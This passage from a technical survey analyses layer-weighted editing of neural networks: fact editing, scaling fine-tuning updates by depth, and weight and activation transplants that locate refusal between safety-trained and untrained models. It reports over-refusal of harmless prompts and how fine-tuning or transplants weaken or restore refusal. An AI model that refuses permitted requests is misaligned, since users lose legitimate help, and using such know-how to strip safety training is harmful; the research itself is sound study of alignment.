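| Llama-3-8B, ZsRE | 88.2 | 92.2 | 93.4 |
| GPT-J, ZsRE | 95.9 | 93.6 | 97.3 |
| GPT-2 XL, ZsRE | 83.7 | 88.9 | 91.1 |

CAKE has the highest score in every row. Between equal shares and BLUE, the better profile depends on the model and the dataset.

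### Why opposed profiles can score the same

In the first row, BLUE and CAKE differ by only 0.3 points, which is within the reported errors, even though BLUE leaves the middle of the range unedited and CAKE spreads the edit over all five layers. CAKE also scores 11.6 points higher than AlphaEdit, although its distribution is much closer to AlphaEdit's equal shares than to BLUE's.

BLUE and CAKE may score alike because both start from the change needed at the last layer of the range and use that layer to complete whatever the earlier edits have left undone. If the last edit succeeds, the rest of the model receives nearly the same vector for the edited prompt, whichever layers contributed to it. The range in Llama-3 also covers only five of the model's 32 layers, so layers 4 and 8 are fairly close together.

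However, the same argument applies to AlphaEdit, which does work on the original prompts. On CounterFact with Llama-3, it succeeded on 99.2% of them, compared with 99.9% for BLUE and 99.95% for CAKE. Its low score is for rephrased prompts, which produce slightly different keys at each layer, so how the edit is distributed across layers could matter more for them. But that doesn't explain why CAKE's small departure from equal shares helps so much.

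Part of CAKE's lead over AlphaEdit may come from differences between runs. Liu and Zhang report three generalisation scores for equal or practically equal shares in Llama-3 on ZsRE: 88.2 for AlphaEdit, 89.4 for CAKE without its weighting, and 91.1 for CAKE with τ = 100. The three methods should be nearly the same, but their scores differ by up to 2.9 points, more than half of CAKE's 5.2-point lead. The reported error for AlphaEdit is 0.14 points, so it doesn't capture whatever caused the difference. The test with large values of τ covers only ZsRE, which leaves the larger gap on CounterFact unexplained.

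### What the ablations show

An ablation removes or alters part of a method to see how much that part contributes. In their ablation, Liu and Zhang first compared three profiles in Llama-3 on ZsRE. The generalisation score was 84.6 for a single-layer edit, 89.4 for an edit shared equally across layers and 93.4 for CAKE.

They also report the effective number of layers for each profile, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. This number is 1 for a single layer, 5 for equal shares and 4.85 for CAKE. Weights that rise steadily from about 15% to 25% would also give 4.85, so CAKE's profile in Llama-3 is less flat than in the example above but still close to uniform. The comparison is stronger evidence for editing several layers than for any particular way of weighting them.

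The same experiments also show that ROME did badly far more because of how it computes each edit than because it edits only one layer. After 2,000 edits to Llama-3, ROME gave the new answer to 1.3% of the original ZsRE prompts, while AlphaEdit's protected edits, also made to a single layer, succeeded on 90.4%.

Liu and Zhang shuffled the tracing scores between layers to test whether the order of the weights matters. Generalisation in Llama-3 fell from 97.9 to 87.3 on CounterFact and from 93.4 to 84.5 on ZsRE. They conclude that CAKE depends on a meaningful ranking of the layers.

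In another test, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the scores, and generalisation fell only to 97.5 and 93.1. An effective number of 4.85 implies that the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.018, so noise nearly three times as large should often have changed the order of the layers. If the order matters as much as the shuffling test suggests, generalisation should have fallen much further, so something else about the shuffled runs may have caused part of their drop.

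Replacing tracing with other measures made little difference. Weighting each layer by the size of its gradient gave 98.0 on CounterFact and 93.1 on ZsRE, so tracing scores aren't essential, even if some form of weighting helps.

Liu and Zhang also checked whether layers with higher tracing scores are better at producing the required change on their own. They ranked the layers in the range by both measures, and the rank correlations averaged 0.60 to 0.80 over four combinations of model and dataset. This need not conflict with the result of Hase and colleagues, who asked whether tracing predicts which facts are easy to edit at a given layer. Liu and Zhang instead compared neighbouring layers by how closely an edit to each one alone reached a target at the last of them. Later layers are nearer to that target, so they may reach it more easily, and in the example above they also have higher tracing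 scores. Depth alone could therefore produce some of the correlation.

### Edited facts that come back

An edited model can score highly and still retain the old fact. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, use the term "superficial editing" for cases where a model gives the new answer but returns to the old one under a different prompt. They edited models to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as president of the United States. The edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct completed "The President of the United States is" with the new answer, but gave the old one when they added the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the prompt.

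They tested three kinds of prefix: a Wikipedia summary about the old answer, the old answer repeated, and a question that mentions it. The table gives the percentage of test cases in which Llama-3 returned to the old answer:

| Method | Layers edited | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | One | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | Several | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| AlphaEdit | Several | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

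Spreading an edit over several layers doesn't reliably prevent edited facts from returning. AlphaEdit had the highest rates for two of the three prefixes, although it scored nearly perfectly on the original prompts. These percentages don't measure how often edited facts return in general, because Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases that had already shown the effect.

To find out where the old answer returns, Xie and colleagues ran an edited model with and without the prefix, then copied residual-stream vectors from the run with the prefix into the run without it, one layer at a time. Copying at the subject's last token mattered mostly in the earlier layers, where the prefix weakened the new answer without strengthening the old one. Copying at the prompt's last token mattered mostly in the later layers, where it made the old answer more likely than the new one.

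They traced the later effect partly to a few attention heads. In Llama-3 edited with ROME, some of the most prominent were in layers 23 to 31, and their outputs pointed towards the old answer. Switching off the prominent heads reduced the old answer's probability from 57.2% to 35.6% and raised the new answer's from 16.5% to 20.7%. The old answer was still ahead, so these heads explain only part of the effect. Xie and colleagues also chose them because their outputs favoured the old answer, so some reduction was to be expected. (Later experiments with randomly chosen heads show why such choices need controls.)

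They interpret the late heads as holding the original knowledge, which would mean the edit overrides the fact without replacing it. That fits the finding that edits work at layers where tracing doesn't locate the fact. But all three prefixes point to the old answer, and the repetition and the question contain it, so the heads could be copying it from the prompt. Putting an unrelated wrong answer in the prefix would help separate the two explanations. If the model repeated that answer just as often, copying would be the more likely cause.

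If Xie and colleagues are right, no way of spreading an edit across layers 4 to 8 would remove the old fact from the attention heads in layers 23 to 31. They suggest also editing the late attention layers, or steering their outputs, but leave this to future work. An edit that included those layers would need a second peak in its layer weighting, near the end of the network, and would have to change attention weights there, which ROME, MEMIT and CAKE do not change.

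## Scaling fine-tuning updates by depth

ROME, MEMIT and CAKE compute a small change for layers that the editor has already picked. Fine-tuning usually changes every layer, and the editor can decide afterwards how much of the change to keep at each one.

### One coefficient, or one per layer

The task vector τ, a term that comes from Ilharco and colleagues (2023), is the change that fine-tuning made to a model's original weights θ₀. An editor can add it back with a single coefficient:

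θ = θ₀ + λτ

Multiplying the fine-tuning update by a coefficient λ gives the original model at λ = 0, the fine-tuned model at λ = 1, and weights halfway between the two at λ = 0.5. Giving each layer its own coefficient λₗ lets the scaling vary with depth.

Researchers scale task vectors mainly to reduce forgetting and to merge models. Fine-tuning on one task often makes a model worse at others, which is called catastrophic forgetting, and a smaller coefficient reverses some of this loss. In merging, the coefficients control how much the combined tasks interfere with each other.

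### LiNeS and the linear ramp

Wang, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *LiNeS*, proposed a coefficient that rises steadily with depth. They worked mainly with CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to text and can therefore sort images into categories without further training. They fine-tuned a 12-layer version on each of eight tasks, such as recognising traffic signs or types of car, and tested each fine-tuned model on its own task and on the other seven. Then they reduced the changes to the early layers:

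λₗ = γ + (1 − γ)(l − 1)/(L − 1)

Here L is the number of layers and γ is the coefficient for the first one. With 12 layers and γ = 0.2, the coefficient is 0.2 at layer 1, 0.56 at layer 6 and 1 at layer 12. The more general form, α + β(l − 1)/(L − 1), runs from α at the first layer to α + β at the last. These are the average accuracies, in per cent:

| Model | Its own task | The other seven tasks |
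|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 48.3 | 48.3 |
| Fine-tuned | 90.5 | 38.0 |
| Fine-tuned, with the ramp | 90.3 | 48.0 |

Fine-tuning had lowered accuracy on the other tasks by 10.3 points. The ramp restored 10.0 of those points and lowered accuracy on the model's own task by only 0.2. However, Wang, Favero and colleagues chose γ for each model partly by its accuracy on those other tasks. Someone editing a model without knowing in advance which abilities to protect couldn't choose γ this way.

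In the reverse experiment, they reduced the changes to the deep layers instead. They report the results only in a chart, where accuracy on the model's own task falls sharply and accuracy on the other tasks recovers less than with the original ramp. This is a useful control because shrinking any part of an update weakens the edit overall. If the reversed ramp is an exact mirror image of the original, both have the same total strength at any given γ.

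Fine-tuning with some layers frozen gave similar results. Models with their first six layers frozen reached 90.4% on their own task, so learning the task doesn't require changing the early layers. But these models still dropped to 46.8% on the other tasks, and models with only the last layer trained dropped to 46.6%, so changes to late layers cause some of the forgetting.

The best evidence that the shape of the ramp matters, and not just its strength, comes from 70 versions of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Scaling the whole fine-tuning update by a single coefficient, varied from 0 to 1, traces a curve of accuracy on ImageNet against accuracy on unusual images, such as sketches. When Wang, Favero and colleagues applied a ramp from 0.5 to 1 before varying the overall strength, the average curve was higher for all five sets of unusual images, and no uniform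 coefficient could match the ramp's results.

The ramp also helped when they merged the eight task vectors by simple addition, raising average accuracy from 69.7% to 74.2%. They tuned the overall strength of both versions. The ramp ran from 0.125 to 0.425, averaging 0.275.

Its exact curve seems to matter less than the fact that it rises:

| Coefficients | 8 tasks merged | 20 tasks merged |
|---|---|---|
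| Uniform | 69.7 | 60.3 |
| Linear ramp | 74.2 | 63.4 |
| Square-root ramp (rises early) | 73.9 | 62.4 |
| Quadratic ramp (rises late) | 73.8 | 64.6 |

Wang, Favero and colleagues also compared the ramp with two methods that train a coefficient for each layer. Neither method has a built-in assumption about depth, but their average coefficients were close to the ramp.

### LARV's layer scores

In LARV, Wang, Deng and colleagues also scale merged task vectors by layer, but they calculate the scales from the weights alone. They describe their method as the first to make this kind of merging depend on the layer, although LiNeS had already done so. Their argument for scaling by layer includes the two-layer counterexample in the theory section.

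LARV gives each layer a score that combines three quantities. One is the square root of relative depth, l/L, so layer 12 of 12 scores twice as high as layer 3 if the other two are equal.

Another measure is the effective rank of the original weights divided by that of the update. If the original matrix spreads its strength over about 500 directions and the update over about 100, the ratio is 5. Wang, Deng and colleagues take a high ratio as a sign that the update contains structured information rather than noise.

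The third quantity measures conflict and lowers the score. It is based on AB − BA, where A is the original matrix and B is the update, and this difference is zero when the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Wang, Deng and colleagues introduce it as conflict with other tasks, but the formula compares the merged update only with the original weights. Two tasks could require opposite changes without producing a high value, so the measure doesn't directly detect the problem in their counterexample.

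The default version of LARV then multiplies the update by 0.5 in the lowest-scoring third of layers, by 1 in the middle third and by 1.5 in the highest-scoring third. A continuous version turns each score into a multiplier between 0.5 and 1.5.

They tested LARV on top of several merging rules, including TIES, which drops small changes and resolves sign conflicts, and Iso-C, which evens out the strength of the merged update's main directions. With eight tasks and the 12-layer CLIP model, LARV raised average accuracy from 71.9% to 76.2% under TIES and from 82.8% to 85.9% under Iso-C. In a larger CLIP model, it raised Iso-C's accuracy only from 92.1% to 92.6%.

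A stronger edit overall doesn't explain these gains. The three default scales average 1, the same as the uniform edit. Raising the uniform scale to 1.5 changed TIES's accuracy only to 72.7% and lowered Iso-C's.

But most of the improvement comes from depth. In the next table, the linear ramp runs from 0.5 to 1.5, and the three steps are 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in order of depth. Neither the ramp nor the steps use the other two quantities. B/32 and B/16 are 12-layer models that divide images into larger and smaller patches respectively, and L/14 is a larger model.

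| Rule and model | Uniform | Linear ramp | Three steps | Continuous LARV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIES, B/32 | 71.9 | 75.9 | 76.3 | 77.4 |
| TIES, B/16 | 77.6 | 79.1 | 79.3 | 79.2 |
| TIES, L/14 | 83.8 | 85.7 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| Iso-C, B/32 | 82.8 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 85.7 |
| Iso-C, B/16 | 88.1 | 88.6 | 88.8 | 79.3 |
| Iso-C, L/14 | 92.1 | 92.4 | 92.5 | 87.5 |

The full score beats the ramp in most rows but is far worse than a uniform edit in two. Wang, Deng and colleagues avoid these failures in their main results by reporting whichever version of LARV did better for each rule and model. That choice requires labelled test data, which weakens the claim that the method works without data. A plain ramp would be safer for someone who has no data.

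### Ramp and bell at equal strength

Wang, Deng and colleagues also set the scales of the early, middle and late thirds of the B/32 model by hand. Their results include numbers for the comparison that LiNeS shows only in a chart. Leaving the early third unedited and applying a scale of 1.5 to the rest gave 77.0% under TIES, while leaving the late third unedited instead gave 61.6%. Under Iso-C the figures were 84.0% and 68.4%. (They write that no setting with frozen layers matches a uniform edit, but 77.0% is well above every uniform score for TIES.)

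The same data allow a rough comparison of a ramp with a bell curve over the middle layers, the shape used in the honesty experiments. TSV-M is another merging rule, which reduces the overlap between tasks:

| Early, middle and late scale | Sum | TIES | Iso-C | TSV-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 | 64.6 | 74.6 | 77.6 |
| 0, 1.5, 0 | 1.5 | 65.2 | 71.2 | 69.8 |
| 0, 0, 1.5 | 1.5 | 65.2 | 73.9 | 74.3 |
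| 0, 1, 0.5 | 1.5 | 68.1 | 77.1 | 78.6 |
| 0, 1.5, 1 | 2.5 | 74.7 | 82.5 | 81.3 |
| 0, 1, 1.5 | 2.5 | 75.4 | 83.7 | 83.4 |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because they have the same sum and the same sum of squares. The ramp beats the profile that peaks in the middle by 0.7 to 2.1 points.

When the scales for the three thirds summed to 1.5, putting everything in one third did poorly in most cases, and the best profile had a scale of 1 in the middle third and 0.5 in the last. The experiment did not test the reverse, with 0.5 in the middle and 1 at the end, which might have done better still. The best profile's advantage over the uniform edit also depends on whether the two are matched by sum or by sum of squares. A uniform edit with the same sum of squares would have a scale of about 0.65. Interpolating between the scores for uniform scales of 0.5 and 1 suggests it would reach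 about 66.7% under TIES, 76.9% under Iso-C and 79.2% under TSV-M, matching or beating the best profile in two of the three cases.

### From image models to language models

The usual explanation for the ramp is that early layers of image models detect general features, such as edges and textures, that many tasks share, while late layers are more specific to a task. Language models may not divide the work this way. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) concludes that they don't fully use their depth to build new, higher-level features, regardless of their size or the task's difficulty. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that the vectors neighbouring layers add to the residual stream are only weakly related in direction, and argues that language models don't assemble features step by step. Neither finding directly shows which layers'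 fine-tuning changes to keep, but both make it risky to assume that the ramp carries over to language models.

Wang, Favero and colleagues tested the ramp on T5, an older Google language model with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the answer. Applying the ramp to the decoder preserved accuracy on the fine-tuned task and slightly improved it on the other tasks. Applying it to the encoder reduced accuracy on the fine-tuned task. They therefore used the ramp only in the decoder, which improved the results of simple-addition merging by 2.6 to 4.5 points on three sets of tasks.

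This only partly supports a ramp, because the input passes through the encoder first. With the encoder's changes at full strength, the scaling across the whole model starts high, drops where the decoder begins and then rises again. Fine-tuning T5 had also improved its accuracy on the other tasks, so there was no forgetting for the ramp to reverse.

Their experiment with Llama-2-7B is closer to current language models, most of which are decoder-only. They merged two versions of the model, one trained to write summaries that people prefer and the other to write summaries faithful to the source. The ramp gave better combinations of the two qualities than a uniform edit did. But the ramp ran from 1 to 2, while the uniform coefficient was 1, so the ramp's total strength was 50% higher. Without a comparison to a uniform edit at 1.5, we can't tell whether the ramp's shape helped.

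When Wang, Deng and colleagues merged versions of T5 for eight language tasks, LARV improved accuracy slightly, by 0.2 to 0.7 points depending on the merging rule. They report one score for each setting and no margin of error, so the smallest gains may be noise.

### Steer2Edit's choice of components

A ramp and a bell curve both assume that strength varies smoothly with depth. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the profile from the model's own activity. It turns steering vectors into weight edits of individual attention heads and MLP neurons in language models.

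For each layer, they compute one steering vector for the attention part and one for the MLP part. Each component i then gets a score gᵢ, the cosine similarity between its average output and the steering vector v for its part of the layer. A component that normally writes along v scores above zero, and one that writes against it scores below zero. The edit to its output matrix has rank one:

Wᵢ′ = Wᵢ + λᵢ v̂ k̂ᵢᵀ

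Here v̂ is v rescaled to length 1, and k̂ᵢ is Wᵢᵀv rescaled in the same way. This choice of k̂ᵢ makes the edit strongest on inputs for which the component already writes strongly along v or against it. The strength is

λᵢ = sign(gᵢ) · max(|gᵢ| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

where ρ limits the size of the edits and α determines how many components are left alone. With ρ = 0.12 and α = 0.5, a head with a score of 0.05 gets no edit, a head with 0.12 gets a strength of 1, and a head with −0.18 gets −2. The negative edit weakens a head that works against the wanted behaviour, which a bell curve can't do.

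Dividing by the size of each component's output is essential. When Sun and colleagues left this step out, components in layers with large outputs dominated the edit, and average accuracy on unrelated tasks fell from 54.4% to 9.4%.

The edits for different behaviours are distributed quite differently:

- For refusing harmful requests, the edits affect a small number of attention heads, mostly in later layers.
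- For truthfulness, they also affect a small number of attention heads. In Gemma-2-2B most of these edits are negative.
- For shorter reasoning, they affect many MLP neurons across many layers.

The late refusal edits seem to conflict with the probing and steering results, many of which pointed to layers a quarter to halfway up the model. But Sun and colleagues compute their refusal vectors by averaging over all the tokens in the answers. Heads that contribute to the wording of a refusal would score highly on this measure even if earlier layers determined whether the model refuses.

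The spread of the reasoning edits also depends partly on the score threshold, since a lower threshold selects more neurons. At the middle of the ranges Sun and colleagues selected, an MLP neuron needed a score of about 0.09 to be edited for reasoning length in Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and about 0.2 to be edited for truthfulness in Llama-3-8B.

The truthfulness edits raised the share of questions on which Llama-3-8B preferred a true answer to a plausible false one from 40.3% to 53.1%. Average accuracy on maths, coding and common-sense tests fell from 65.8% to 62.7%. AlphaEdit, applied to the MLP of one layer about a third of the way up the model, scored 39.9% for truthfulness. Its lower score may be because it edited only one layer, or because it left the attention heads unchanged.

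The gain in truthfulness should be interpreted with some caution, because guessing would score 50% on this test. A version of Steer2Edit without the rule that leaves weak components unedited scored 58.0% for truthfulness and 0% on the other tests, so a model that fails everything else can still score above chance here. The normal version clearly did not damage the model this badly, but some of its gain could still come from disturbing the model's preference for common misconceptions rather than making it better at recognising the truth.

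The edits cut Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average answer on a set of maths problems from 6,675 tokens to 4,045, with an accuracy of 89.7%. A variant of the method that barely shortened the reasoning, to 6,389 tokens, scored 96.9%, so the shorter reasoning probably reduced accuracy somewhat. Steering at a single layer had almost no effect on length, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the behaviour being spread over many layers.

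### What the edit has to preserve

Even for one behaviour, the best profile can change with what the editor wants to protect. Suppose an edit adds 1 point to the behaviour per unit of strength in the early layers and 2 points in the middle and late ones. Suppose also that the damage it does at each depth is ½dw², where w is the strength and d is how easily edits at that depth do harm. The best strength is then the benefit divided by d. With some invented values for d:

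| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit per unit of strength | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| d for performance on other tasks | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Best strength to protect other tasks | 0.25 | 1 | 2 |
| d for fluent text | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Best strength to protect fluency | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |

The best profile is a ramp in one case and peaks in the middle layers in the other, even though the behaviour and the layers that affect it are the same in both.

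Something similar may explain why late layers worked best in the image experiments and middle layers in the honesty experiments. CLIP only has to pick a category, whereas a language model also has to write coherent text, and strong steering in late layers can garble it, as Khindkar and Povarova found in Gemma. When editing facts, too, the best layers for limiting side effects were often not the best for other goals.

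But the image and honesty experiments also differ in the kind of model and edit. The unreviewed honesty edit of a Qwen model comes closest to a direct test, but its two versions differed in total strength. A better test would apply one honesty task vector to a language model as a ramp, a bell curve and a uniform edit, all with the same total strength. It would measure honesty, fluency and performance on unrelated tasks separately. If the ramp did best on unrelated tasks and the bell curve on fluency, the choice between them would depend on which of these the editor most wanted to preserve.

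## Transplants: moving weights and activations between aligned and unaligned models

A transplant is a layer-weighted edit that scales a fine-tuning update by 1 in some layers and by 0 in the rest. The model then has the fine-tuned weights in the chosen layers and its original weights everywhere else. This directly tests where training put a behaviour. To test refusal, the experimenter copies part of a model that refuses harmful requests into a version that answers them, and counts the refusals.

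In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari ran this test on two pairs of models. The first pair, with 28 layers each, is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and RealSafe-R1-7B, a version trained for safety on about 10,000 harmful requests and 5,000 jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around refusals). The second pair, with 32 layers each, is Llama-3.1-8B and a safety-trained relative, saferlhf_ultra_sft.

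The researchers kept only harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart answered. Apart from the randomness of sampling, the counterpart should therefore never refuse when nothing is copied into it and always refuse when everything is. The researchers read all the answers themselves and counted only explicit refusals.

### Attention weights and MLP weights

The table gives the number of refusals after four transplants. The two half-model transplants copy both attention and MLP weights. TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench are existing sets of harmful prompts.

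| Model pair and prompts | All attention weights | All MLP weights | First half of the layers | Second half of the layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe, 100 new prompts | 8 | 61 | 24 | 44 |
| RealSafe, 30 from TwinPrompt | 5 | 19 | 8 | 9 |
| RealSafe, 30 from SGXSTest | 2 | 17 | 11 | 11 |
| RealSafe, 30 from AdvBench | 10 | 27 | 10 | 18 |
| Llama, 30 from TwinPrompt | 5 | 21 | 18 | 0 |
| Llama, 30 from SGXSTest | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
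| Llama, 30 from AdvBench | 0 | 17 | 10 | 0 |

Transplanting the MLP weights produced at least 2.7 times as many refusals as transplanting the attention weights in every row. This is the clearest result in the paper, but the MLP transplant is a much larger edit, because the MLPs in RealSafe's Qwen architecture hold about seven times as many weights as the attention layers. On the 100 new prompts, the two transplants produced roughly the same number of refusals per weight copied.

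The attention weights also matter more than their score when transplanted alone suggests. RealSafe refused all 100 prompts, while the transplant with all of its MLPs refused 61. Sampling may explain some of the other 39 refusals, but the rest must depend on the attention weights and the few parts that neither transplant copied, such as the embeddings. The attention weights may have little effect unless the trained MLPs are also in place.

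### A small peak on a wide spread

Zong and colleagues then divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and copied one block at a time. On the 100 new prompts, copying layers 8 to 11 (counting from 0) produced 13 refusals. Layers 20 to 23 produced 11, layers 4 to 7 produced 8, and each of the other four blocks produced 4 to 7. The researchers conclude that refusal is concentrated in the middle of the network.

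The peak in those scores is slight. The seven separate scores total between 51 and 60, so an even spread would give each block 7 to 9 refusals, and the best block has only about 1.5 to 1.8 times its even share. Its lead over layers 20 to 23 is far too small to rule out chance, because with 100 prompts and scores near 12%, the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is about 4.6 points. If the second-highest score is not due to chance, the profile has two peaks with a dip between them, which no single bell curve would fit.

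The main argument for the middle layers is that layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, one for each combination of two model pairs and three benchmarks. But they never led by more than one refusal out of 30. In two of the searches they tied with other blocks on refusals, and came first only after counting answers that were safe without being explicit refusals.

A lead of one refusal means little, because the answers come from random sampling. The researchers built three RealSafe hybrids by adding the same seven blocks in different orders. With all seven added, the hybrids are identical, yet they refused 3, 3 and 6 of the same 30 harmless prompts. Still, the block at layers 8 to 11 probably has a small advantage, because it led more often than would be likely if all the blocks were equally good.

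Larger transplants, which copied the first five, middle five or last five layers of RealSafe, gave 8 refusals each time. This counts against the middle layers in general as the location of refusal, but not against layers 8 to 11, because five layers centred on the middle of a 28-layer model would include at most one of them.

The results of transplanting each half of the layers are harder to reconcile with the claim. Layers 8 to 11 lie in the first half of both models, but in RealSafe the second half produced 44 refusals and the first half 24, a difference of about three standard errors. In the Llama pair, the first half produced more refusals and the second half almost none. An edit window centred using the results from one pair would therefore be badly placed for the other.

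The two pairs may not be comparable, though. The paper describes saferlhf_ultra_sft as a fine-tune of the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B, but calls its counterpart only Llama-3.1-8B. If that is the plain pretrained model, the two differ in both Meta's instruction training and the safety training, and every transplant between them carries some of each.

### Blocks that depend on each other

The effects of the blocks don't simply add up. In the first half of RealSafe, the three complete blocks gave a combined 25 to 28 refusals when copied separately, and copying the whole half gave 24. In the second half, the three complete blocks gave a combined 22 to 25, but copying the whole half gave 44. The later layers seem to depend on each other, or on the attention weights between them, more than the early layers do.

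Zong and colleagues studied these interactions with a greedy search, which starts from the best single block and at each step adds whichever remaining block raises refusals most. On the 100 prompts it went as follows:

| Layers added | Refusals after adding them | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 8–11 | 13 | +13 |
| 16–19 | 29 | +16 |
| 20–23 | 42 | +13 |
| 24–27 | 52 | +10 |
| 4–7 | 54 | +2 |
| 12–15 | 64 | +10 |
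| 0–3 | 61 | −3 |

Layers 16 to 19 produced at most 7 refusals on their own, but added 16 when combined with layers 8 to 11. Three of the first four blocks are in the second half of the network, which fits that half's higher score.

The Llama pair has an even stronger interaction. On TwinPrompt, layers 20 to 23 produced no refusals on their own, but adding them after the other seven blocks raised refusals from 12 to 21. On SGXSTest, adding the same layers lowered refusals from 8 to 4. A single measure of these layers' importance to refusal would therefore be wrong in at least one of the two cases.

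The researchers place more emphasis on the falls in score, such as the one from 64 to 61. Five of their six searches on the 30-prompt sets contain a fall, and they infer that some aligned blocks interfere with each other. Most of the falls are small enough to be sampling noise, and the search method itself makes a fall at the last step likely. Each earlier step keeps the highest of several noisy scores, which tends to overstate the result. The last step has only one block left to add, so its score is not overstated in this way.

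Interactions this strong are evidence against the assumption that the layers' contributions roughly add up, although that assumption was meant for changes much smaller than a transplant. Zong and colleagues copied every chosen matrix at full strength, so their results can't show how a uniform edit would compare. Copying all the layers at half strength has the same plain sum as copying half of them at full strength. The half-strength copy might produce more refusals, because it changes every block that the others depend on, or fewer, if refusal appears only when some blocks are fully replaced.

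### Refusals of harmless prompts

The hybrid with all of RealSafe's MLP weights refused the most harmful prompts, but it also refused the most harmless ones, 33 of 100. Transplanting the attention weights led to 2 refusals of harmless prompts, the first half of the layers to 4, the second half to 7, and layers 8 to 11 alone to 1.

Zong and colleagues selected the harmless prompts in the same way as the harmful ones, keeping those that RealSafe refused and its counterpart answered. RealSafe itself would therefore refuse nearly all of them, and the hybrid's 33% refusal rate on these prompts does not mean that it would refuse a third of ordinary requests. The MLP weights carried over 61% of RealSafe's justified refusals and 33% of its mistaken ones, so the hybrid is somewhat better than RealSafe at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

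Transplanting the second half of the layers did better still, with 44 justified and 7 mistaken refusals. Someone adding refusal to a model might prefer this transplant to the full set of MLPs, even though it produces fewer refusals in total.

In the greedy search, mistaken refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1 with one block to 23 with six and 33 with seven. These counts can't show that six blocks are a better compromise than seven, because the paper lists a different order of blocks for the harmless prompts than for the harmful ones. The six-block hybrid that refused 64 harmful prompts lacks layers 0 to 3, whereas the one that refused 23 harmless prompts lacks layers 16 to 19, so the two scores belong to different models.

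Mistaken refusals accompany justified ones partly because models represent wrongly refused prompts and harmful prompts similarly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, trained probes on harmful and ordinary prompts in three open models. The probes classed most of the harmless prompts from a benchmark of wrongly refused requests as harmful. But the ordinary prompts came from a general set of instructions, so the probes may have learned to detect alarming words instead of harmful intent. The RealSafe hybrid must have some information that separates harmful prompts from wrongly refused ones, or it would have refused both at similar rates.

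### The earlier case for safety layers

The idea that a band of middle layers holds refusal is older than these transplants. In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) measured the angles between last-token activations at each layer of four safety-trained chat models. They compared the angle between two ordinary prompts with the angle between an ordinary prompt and a harmful one. The two angles were about equal in the first few layers. From some middle layer onwards, the angle for the ordinary-harmful pair was clearly larger, and the gap grew before levelling off. Three of the models also have a released version from before safety training, and none of these versions showed a gap.

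To find the edges of the band, Li and colleagues multiplied the weights in a range of layers by a factor slightly above 1 and counted how many of 721 harmless but alarming-sounding prompts the model refused. They kept the range that gave the most refusals. For Llama-2-7B-chat this was layers 6 to 14, where scaling the weights raised the count from 169 to 297.

They assume that adding an irrelevant layer to the range dilutes the effect of the relevant ones. But when they extended Llama-2's range by one layer, to start at layer 5, the count fell from 297 to 189. A layer irrelevant to refusal should hardly have changed it. Layer 5 may matter as much as the layers above it, but in a way that stronger weights disrupt. The edge of the band would then mark where this kind of edit stops helping, not necessarily where the relevant layers begin.

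Li and colleagues' best evidence comes from freezing the safety layers during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the data are harmless. After they fine-tuned the four models on ordinary conversations, the share of harmful requests that the models answered rose by an average of 25.5 percentage points. With the safety layers frozen, it rose by only 3.5 points, and the models learned the new task about as well as they did without freezing.

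Two controls suggest that the protection depends on which layers are frozen, and not only on the model changing less overall. Freezing the same proportion of individual neurons that an earlier study had linked to safety gave almost no protection. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 43.7% of harmful requests with those neurons frozen, 44.4% with nothing frozen and 9.6% with the safety layers frozen. Li and colleagues also report that freezing other ranges of consecutive layers did not protect the model. When the fine-tuning data included many harmful examples, however, Llama-2 answered 68.3% of harmful requests even with its safety layers frozen, compared with 93.5% without freezing.

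Other work only partly supports this location. In a concurrent paper, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) used the same term for the layers whose absence most weakened a model's safety. According to Li and colleagues, the two papers' ranges for Llama-2-Chat differ entirely. The 2026 transplants fit this location better, since layers 8 to 11 fall inside the range for Llama-2. But in the Llama pair, transplanting the MLPs of those four layers produced at most 2 refusals out of 30.

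Freezing and transplanting the same layers can give different results that are both correct. Freezing tests whether refusal survives when certain layers are left unchanged, while a transplant tests whether those layers are enough to produce refusal in a model that lacks it. A band of layers could detect harm but have no effect in a model whose other layers don't respond to the signal.

Li and colleagues also copied the second half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct into its pretrained version, which then answered questions much more sensibly but still refused nothing. This matches the Llama pair of Zong and colleagues, where the second half produced 0, 2 and 0 refusals out of 30, but contrasts with the 44 refusals out of 100 in RealSafe. RealSafe belongs to a family of models that write out their reasoning before they answer, so its refusals may depend more on late layers that act while it writes. This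 explanation is speculative, and the pairs also differ in architecture and training data.

### Copying activations instead of weights

In activation patching, an experimenter leaves the weights unchanged and copies activations from the trained model into the untrained one while both process the same text. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, applied this to the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B and its instruct version.

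The test used 80 pairs of answers from a dataset in which people had marked one answer as better. For each pair, Chaudhury measured how much more probable the model found the preferred answer than the rejected one:

Δ = log p(preferred answer) − log p(rejected answer)

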